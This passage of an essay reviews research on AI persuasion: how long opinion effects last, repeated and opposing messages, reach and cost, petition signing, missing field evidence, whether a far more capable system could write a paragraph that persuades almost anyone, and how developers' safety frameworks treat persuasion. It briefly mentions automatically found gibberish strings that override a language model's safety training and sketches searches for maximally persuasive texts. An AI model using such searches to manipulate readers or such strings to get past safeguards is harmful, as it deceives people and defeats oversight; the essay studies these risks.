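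The best data on how long AI persuasion lasts come from conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports a rougher figure of about half from David Rand, one of the researchers, and one-third for a similar experiment on the 2024 US presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on that experiment, also gives one-third.

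The 2026 contest between AI and human experts had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards (points) | Effect 5–10 months later (95% interval) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

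The AI's lead over the human canvassers shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. Its effect kept at least as large a share of its original size as theirs did, although the researchers had thought it might fade faster because the AI's long, rapid messages gave people less time to evaluate the claims. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser still gave detectably more to Save the Children than the control group.

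Opinions seem to drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. If 39% of an effect survived each month, less than 1% would be left after five months, but 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, and the researchers didn't preregister the longer follow-up, so this is only a rough guess at how the effect fades over time.

There is no clear sign that the effects of static texts fade faster than those of conversations. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, asked people to read one of five opinion articles. The articles moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 8 points out of 100, and roughly half of that remained a month later. The effect lasted slightly better than that of talking to GPT-4o, although an opinion article is several times longer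 than 200 words.

The effects of advertisements have been less lasting. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, randomised when and how heavily a state governor's campaign advertised in different areas. Daily polls showed a strong effect that had largely vanished about a week later. Changes in factual beliefs can last much longer. When Costello and colleagues used a chatbot to argue against conspiracy theories, the drop in belief showed no sign of fading after two months.

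The subject may therefore matter as much as the format. To separate the two, researchers would have to follow up with both people who read a text and people who had a conversation about the same issue. Suppose a paragraph moves people by 7 points, and researchers want to know whether 20% or 40% of that remains after a month. The difference is 1.4 points, which would take about 3,200 people per group to detect reliably, given the spread of 20 points assumed earlier for adjusted ratings. That is affordable, but researchers would have to recruit more people at the start because many won't come back.

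### Twelve weekly messages

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rate of decay. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a campaign sends one message a week, each message adds 6 points, and a fixed share r of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. Just after message number n, the total is:

total = 6 × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

| Share kept each week | After 12 messages (points) | Four weeks after the last one | Limit if the messages never stop |
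|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 0.7 | 12 |
| 80% | 27.9 | 11.4 | 30 |
| 95% | 55.2 | 44.9 | 120 (impossible) |

If a persuasive effect keeps 80% of its strength each week, about 40% is left after a month, close to the result for GPT-4o. At that rate, 12 weekly paragraphs would move people nearly five times as far as one. If the effect instead faded like that of the governor's advertisements, people would be barely more persuaded after the twelfth paragraph than after the first.

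The calculation assumes that every message works as well as the first, but by the twelfth week readers have probably heard most of the arguments. If each message were 10% weaker than the one before, the total in the 80% row would peak at about 16 points after six messages and then fall to 13 by the twelfth, because later messages would add less than readers lost each week. If each message had only half the effect of the previous one, the total would peak at 7.8 points after the second.

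Repeating a claim can still make it more convincing, at least if the claim is factual. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, showed students lists of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart, with some statements appearing on every list. Students' average confidence that these repeated statements were true rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while their confidence in new statements stayed flat. On a 0–100 scale, those gains equal about 7 points for the first repetition and less than 2 for the second.

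People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) repeated trivia statements up to 27 times and found diminishing returns, with the largest increase in perceived truth at the second encounter.

Repeating a whole argument is riskier. In *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, Cacioppo and Petty (1979) played students the same persuasive message one, three or five times. Agreement first rose and then fell as the number of repetitions increased. A language model can reword a message every week at almost no cost, which might keep readers from getting bored but doesn't give them a new reason to agree.

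These experiments are a long way from a real test of accumulation, which would send people a different AI-written paragraph on one policy every week for several months. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* predicts that repeated contact will matter more than skill. It argues that people have good evolutionary reasons not to change their behaviour much after a short exchange with someone they don't trust, but that friends and partners probably influence them a great deal. If so, an AI system that people spend hours with every week could shape their opinions without being an exceptional persuader, while the anonymous writer of a single paragraph couldn't influence them in this way.

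### When the other side replies

Many campaigns also face an opponent who is sending messages. Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, gave people opposing messages on the same issue, either together or separated by days or weeks. Opposing messages that arrived together cancelled out. When time passed between them, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with the opinion they had formed.

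In the weekly calculation, opposition matters more than almost anything else. If two equally good campaigns alternate weeks, each sending one message on its turn, and 80% of the accumulated effect survives each week, opinion eventually swings between 3.3 points either side of where it started. A campaign with no opponent, sending a message every week, would approach 30 points.

Cheap persuasive text may therefore make the most difference where nobody argues the other side, for example on an obscure regulation or a local ballot measure. It may make less difference in a presidential race, where both sides can afford the same models.

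### Reach

Hackenburg and colleagues note that pieces of online content differ far more in how much exposure they get than in how persuasive each exposure is. For example, a post that moved 2 million people by 1 point would produce about 15 times as much total opinion change as a conversation that moved 10,000 people by 13 points.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used two survey experiments and a real-world simulation exercise to account for both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that they found AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds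 that AI and traditional campaigning were equally persuasive and that traditional methods currently scale better.

The saving is modest for a technology that writes almost free of charge, and some arithmetic suggests why:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to engage ÷ share of those people who change their vote

If it costs $1 to get one person's attention and 2% of the people reached change their vote, each persuaded voter costs $50. A text twice as persuasive would cut that to $25. Making the text cheaper to write would save almost nothing, because nearly all of the $1 is spent on getting the person's attention.

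### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to do something, such as vote, donate or sign a petition. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 14,779 UK adults and randomly assigned them to talk to an AI about either a real petition or a neutral subject. The petitions covered causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign one, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

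Talking to the AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also made people 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the organisation behind the petition rather than switch it to another charity.

Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05, and across eight persuasion strategies it was 0.18. These low correlations are weak evidence that the two effects are independent, because there are so few data points. A true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 would fit the first result, and anything from −0.6 to 0.8 would fit the second. The eight strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so a relationship with opinion change would be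 hard to detect.

A further exploratory analysis found that the effect on opinions came mainly from people who didn't already support the cause, while the effect on signing came mainly from people who did. A check suggested that this difference didn't arise because supporters had too little room to move up the rating scale. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons doesn't need another argument against them, but may need a prompt to fill in a form.

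The petition experiments tested only conversations, but an older field experiment used static text. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) tested several kinds of letter mailed to Michigan households before a primary election. The most effective one listed which members of the household and which neighbours had voted in past elections, and promised an updated list after the primary. Turnout was 37.8% among people who received it and 29.7% among those who received no letter. The letter made no case for any candidate or policy, and any competent model could write it. It worked because of the voting records and the threat to publish them.

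### Where is the persuasion outside surveys?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is still no evidence of AI's persuasive power outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency in the world has access to models that beat human experts in those studies. He blames a lack of attention, writing in his subtitle that AI systems can out-debate people but "can't make you listen".

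Simon also considers persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention and then change an opinion they already hold. He and Sacha Altay had made a similar case about elections in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't panic yet*, where they argue that the worst predictions failed partly because of how people choose whom to trust and listen to. Rand, whose experiments found large effects, agrees that people have to engage with a chatbot before it can persuade them, and AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes this as a high bar.

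Field experiments on repeated advertising support the view that many short messages add up to little. *A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment Shows How Digital Advertising Affects Voter Turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised test of an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of online advertisements against Donald Trump in 2020. The programme had no detectable effect on overall turnout. It seems to have raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump.

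Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*. They removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks and detected no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. If short messages added up as they do in the 80% row of the table, months of them should have had a clearer effect.

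But people, not AI, made those advertisements, which were about two of the best-known politicians in the world. Even a single message has very little effect on voters' opinions of them. The experiments are strong evidence about presidential campaigns but weaker evidence about a policy that voters have hardly considered.

The absence of visible effects is also weak evidence that there are none, because moderate effects are almost impossible for outsiders to detect. Suppose an AI campaign reaches one voter in ten and changes the votes of 2% of them. That is 0.2% of all votes, enough to decide a very close election. But a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and election results shift by more than 0.2 points for many other reasons.

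The campaign could detect the effect by withholding its messages from a random group. To find a 2-point difference, it would need to know the votes of about 10,000 people in each group. A covert operation has no reason to publish the results of such a test, and outsiders can't run one because they don't know who received the messages.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably doesn't extend beyond the laboratory. But he finds it surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are, much harder than measuring their ability in mathematics or cybersecurity.

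It may also be too early to tell. The models that beat expert humans date from 2025 and 2026, and campaigns take time to adopt new methods. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations have begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. They add that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The companies that run these chatbots have much less trouble getting people's attention than a campaign that has to interrupt strangers.

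People are easier to reach with a short text than with a campaign chatbot. A person has to decide to talk to a chatbot and then keep typing, whereas a paragraph in a social media feed can have its effect in the minute before the reader scrolls on. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. Going by the figures in their 2025 study, a conversation changes people's views about one and a half times as much as a paragraph does, so a campaign that could get twice as many people to read a paragraph as to hold a conversation would have a larger total effect with the paragraph.

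## Could a far more capable system write a paragraph that breaks the pattern?

Researchers have mostly tested paragraphs written by people, or by models simply asked for a persuasive argument. A far more capable system might write something quite different, so a plateau among existing models doesn't rule out a later jump. "Superhuman persuasion" can mean persuading better than the best humans, as AI already does in conversation, or being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. Only the second would clearly break the pattern, and the system would have to do it in about 200 words.

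### The worry and the doubts

In October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. In the weak sense, his forecast has held up fairly well for text conversations, but he didn't say whether he meant a paragraph, a conversation or years of daily contact.

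Altman returned to the subject two years later in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Someone had once warned him never to think himself immune to propaganda: "They just haven't found the right thing for you yet." If that is true, an exceptionally persuasive text may exist for each of us, and a capable enough system might find it. But Altman's own worry was that a model the whole world was talking to might slowly and subtly convince people of things without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

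The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* quotes a version of the worry that is closer to the case of a single text. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, imagines a system that produces the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. He thinks people could then no longer join a discussion without risking their values. In a sceptical reply, a writer called Benquo suggests that most people may already live in such a world. If you can't safely judge a sophisticated argument, it makes sense to ignore it and look at who is making it. Better arguments would achieve little with such readers, and a persuader would do better to use the name of someone they trust.

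In her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes imagines telling a person that an AI may lie to them and can fake images and videos, then letting them talk to it for as long as they like. She calls the AI "highly competent" if there is about an even chance that the person ends up trusting it above other sources for the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% chance that about $100 million of effort could produce such a system at least a year before AI was capable of long-term strategic planning, though she described her numbers as "very made-up".

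Barnes gives arguments on both sides. Some people with brain damage believe, against overwhelming evidence, that impostors have replaced their family, so a human mind can evidently hold an absurd belief with complete conviction. But giving someone a chosen belief seems much harder. The CIA tried to develop mind control in its Cold War programme MKUltra and had little success, although Barnes suspects the programme wasn't well run. She also notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. She would expect more of them to have switched if brief exposure to the right material could transform people's politics.

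Hugo Mercier expects this resistance for an evolutionary reason. If listening to others had usually harmed people, they would have stopped listening, so communication could survive only if listeners were hard to exploit. The record of failed mass persuasion he describes is good evidence that humans can't easily persuade each other, but it includes no attempt by a system much more capable than humans.

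### What the human range tells us

The 2026 contest between AI and human experts offers some evidence on how much skill matters. None of the 318 estimates for individual humans exceeded the AI's average of 13.9 points. The humans also varied little in how persuasive they were. Pooling the groups, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the true effects of persuaders within the same group had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. Elite debaters beat random members of the public by just 3.6 points, despite years of competition and hours of paid research.

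From these distributions, the researchers calculated that a new persuader from any of the groups would have at most a 0.09% chance of beating the AI's average. That figure was for the selected members of the public, who were roughly the best tenth of the tournament's entrants. Taken literally, it means that about one British adult in 10,000, or several thousand people, could beat the AI. The estimate assumes that a bell curve holds far beyond the data, but it shows that the failure of all 318 persuaders to beat the AI doesn't mean that nobody could.

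In conversation, the narrow range of human results didn't mark the maximum. Such a range suggests that skill makes little difference, and from the human results alone, one might have guessed at a ceiling of about 10 points. The AI passed that by 4 points and beat the humans on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Human-written paragraphs might be equally misleading about what is possible in 200 words.

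AI's advantage over humans in conversation probably carries over less to short texts, because it seems to have come mainly from how much the AI could write in the time available. It wrote far more than any human could, and its lead disappeared when the researchers held it to human length and speed. Typing speed limits human persuaders in a conversation, but someone writing a static message can spend a week on 200 words.

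There is also little sign that the AI won through some unfamiliar use of language. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether it sounded more certain than the humans. It used fewer hedges, but also fewer words that exaggerate or emphasise, and adjusting for all of these didn't reduce its lead.

The coaching experiment points the same way. The debaters gained only about 1 point from studying the AI's replies, perhaps because there was no secret technique to learn. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues note that strong board-game players have improved after exposure to AI that beats them, which implies that the AI had found good moves that people had missed.

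However, the researchers told the AI to persuade by giving information, not to look for a paragraph that breaks the pattern. The constrained version also gave information, in fewer words. They didn't train it to make the most of 55 words, so its tie with the debaters doesn't rule out a more persuasive text of that length.

### A very large number of paragraphs

Researchers have tested a tiny share of the possible texts. The 24-model experiment tested 720. Shannon's estimates, used earlier, put 660 to 1,430 bits of information in 200 words of English, which corresponds to between 10¹⁹⁹ and 10⁴³⁰ different texts that would pass as ordinary English.

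The huge number of possible paragraphs doesn't mean that an extraordinarily persuasive one exists. If the effects of paragraphs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier arithmetic on choosing the best of many, the best of 10¹⁹⁹ would beat the average by about 60 points. But we can't use a curve based on a few hundred texts to predict the best of 10¹⁹⁹ paragraphs. Most of those paragraphs are also rewordings of one another, and many aren't about the policy at all.

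A different invented model gives a much less dramatic answer. Suppose that a paragraph consists of ten facts and that its effect is the sum of theirs. Each fact adds 0.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a typical paragraph moves readers by 6 points. The writer can choose from a stock of relevant facts:

| Facts to choose from | Possible sets of ten | Effect of the best set (points) |
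|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 11.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 × 10³³ | 12.7 |

Each row has at least ten billion times as many possible sets as the one before, but the best set improves by less than 2 points. The paragraphs all draw on the same facts, so more combinations don't help much once the writer has found the best ones.

This model leaves out things that could make a text exceptional, such as a single fact that settles the question, as one did for the reader who thought Sydney was the capital of Australia. A far more capable system could be better at finding such facts. For instance, it might notice an arithmetic error in the main study behind a policy, and a paragraph about that error could justifiably change readers' views a lot. But the system couldn't do this for every conclusion its user might choose without making facts up. Overlooked facts also won't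 settle the many political disputes that depend on values.

The case that an undiscovered text could break the pattern is stronger if nobody has searched hard for one, and nobody seems to have done so in public. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, didn't train their 24 models to persuade. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. If reading and rating a paragraph takes two minutes, the same money would buy 150 million readings, nearly 6,000 times the number of participants in the 24-model experiment.

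Barnes recognises a weakness in even a search of that size. The system would learn what changes people's answers immediately after reading, which isn't necessarily what changes their beliefs. It might find a paragraph that raises ratings by 20 points for only five minutes.

### Does the eye offer a precedent?

Research on vision gives some reason to think that people have weaknesses nobody has noticed. Researchers can make a computer mistake one object for another by altering an image so slightly that it looks almost unchanged to a person. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that stronger alterations of this kind could also mislead people who saw the image for less than a tenth of a second. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they wanted. When people were asked which of two altered versions of a picture looked more like a cat, for example,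 they chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance.

The researchers designed the alterations to fool computers, and some of the effect carried over to humans. If text worked the same way, a system could search billions of paragraphs using simulated readers and test only the best few on people.

But the effects in the untimed experiments were small. People's guesses leaned slightly in one direction, and nobody became convinced that a picture of a vase showed a cat. If persuasion followed this precedent, we would expect peculiar wording to make a text slightly more persuasive, perhaps too slightly to notice beside the effect of the facts.

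Manipulative changes are also harder to hide in text than in an image. An image contains thousands of points whose colour can change too slightly to see, whereas a writer can only change whole words or punctuation, which the reader can see. The closest equivalent in text is a string of near-gibberish that overrides a language model's safety training. Researchers have found such strings by automated search, and some work on several models, but there is no reason to think that they persuade people.

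The evolutionary argument suggests that our ancestors had no reason to evolve a defence against an opponent who could adjust individual points of light, because they never faced one. They did face people who tried to talk them into things, which is why Barnes doesn't expect many easy wins in persuasion. A text unlike anything a human would write might get around our defences against persuasion, but the stranger it was, the more likely readers would be to notice and stop trusting it.

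So the visual research makes it somewhat more believable that readers have an undiscovered weakness, but it gives little support to the idea that a paragraph could convince almost anyone.

### What developers are watching for

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025. By then, its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

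OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new, meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale and cost without advanced AI. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, though it doesn't go through them one by one. It instead addresses persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It says it also continues to study how persuasive its models are.

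On present evidence, a short text that moves opinions by 6 points for a few weeks would hardly meet those criteria. A system that was superhuman in the strong sense might meet all five. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is therefore easier to defend if there is a ceiling, but its own framework gives a reason to be careful about assuming one. The framework treats any single test of a model as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. For the dangers it still tracks, OpenAI tries to estimate what a determined adversary could achieve with the best available tools. The published experiments on static messages fall well short of that standard.

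In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion rather than at least keeping it among the less urgent risks it still researches under the framework. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the first version because other companies' frameworks lacked it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

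Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. It refers to change "over the course of interactions" with a model, which suggests conversations more than single paragraphs. It does not define a substantial change as a number of points.

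OpenAI is revising its framework again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's Astra model prompted the revision by coming close to a critical threshold in cybersecurity. Persuasion doesn't appear to have been a reason.

### Results that would count against each side

One paragraph could refute the idea of a general limit near 12 points. It would have to concern an ordinary disputed policy that no single fact settles, and make no false claims. If it moved new readers by 20 points, and another team got the same result with other readers, the limit would be wrong for at least that issue. Several such paragraphs on different issues would make a general limit hard to defend at all.

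Finding such a paragraph would take nearly all the effort, since confirming its effect would require few readers. Suppose a good ordinary paragraph moves people by 7 points and the exceptional one by 20. With the standard deviation of 30 points assumed earlier, fewer than 100 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Evidence for a limit would have to come from a serious search that failed to find a much more persuasive text. Researchers could have a strong model generate and screen 100 candidates, then 10,000, then a million, and test each winner on people who had no part in choosing it. If the winners moved readers by 9, 10 and 10.2 points, a large jump would start to look unlikely, whereas results of 9, 13 and 17 points would be evidence against a nearby ceiling.

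A failed search can't prove that no exceptional text exists. If researchers tested 1,000 texts thoroughly and none was exceptional, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 texts produced by the same method are exceptional. They would learn much less about texts from a different method. Repeated failure would still be informative if the systems doing the searching kept improving at other difficult tasks.

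The comparison with vision suggests a separate test, in which researchers train a model to write paragraphs that shift the opinions of simulated readers, then have a person rewrite each one in plain words while keeping every claim. If both versions persuaded people equally, the original wording would have added nothing to the effect of the claims. If the original were at least 10 points more persuasive, that would be the first real sign that particular wording can change opinions the way altered images change perception, and on a much larger scale.

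The public might not hear about a successful search for some time. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 contest, doesn't allow the researchers to share most of their transcripts, partly for privacy and partly because transcripts labeled with how much each person's views changed could help someone train a more persuasive model. A team that found a paragraph able to move readers 20 points would have a similar reason to keep it private, and so would a campaign that wanted to use it.
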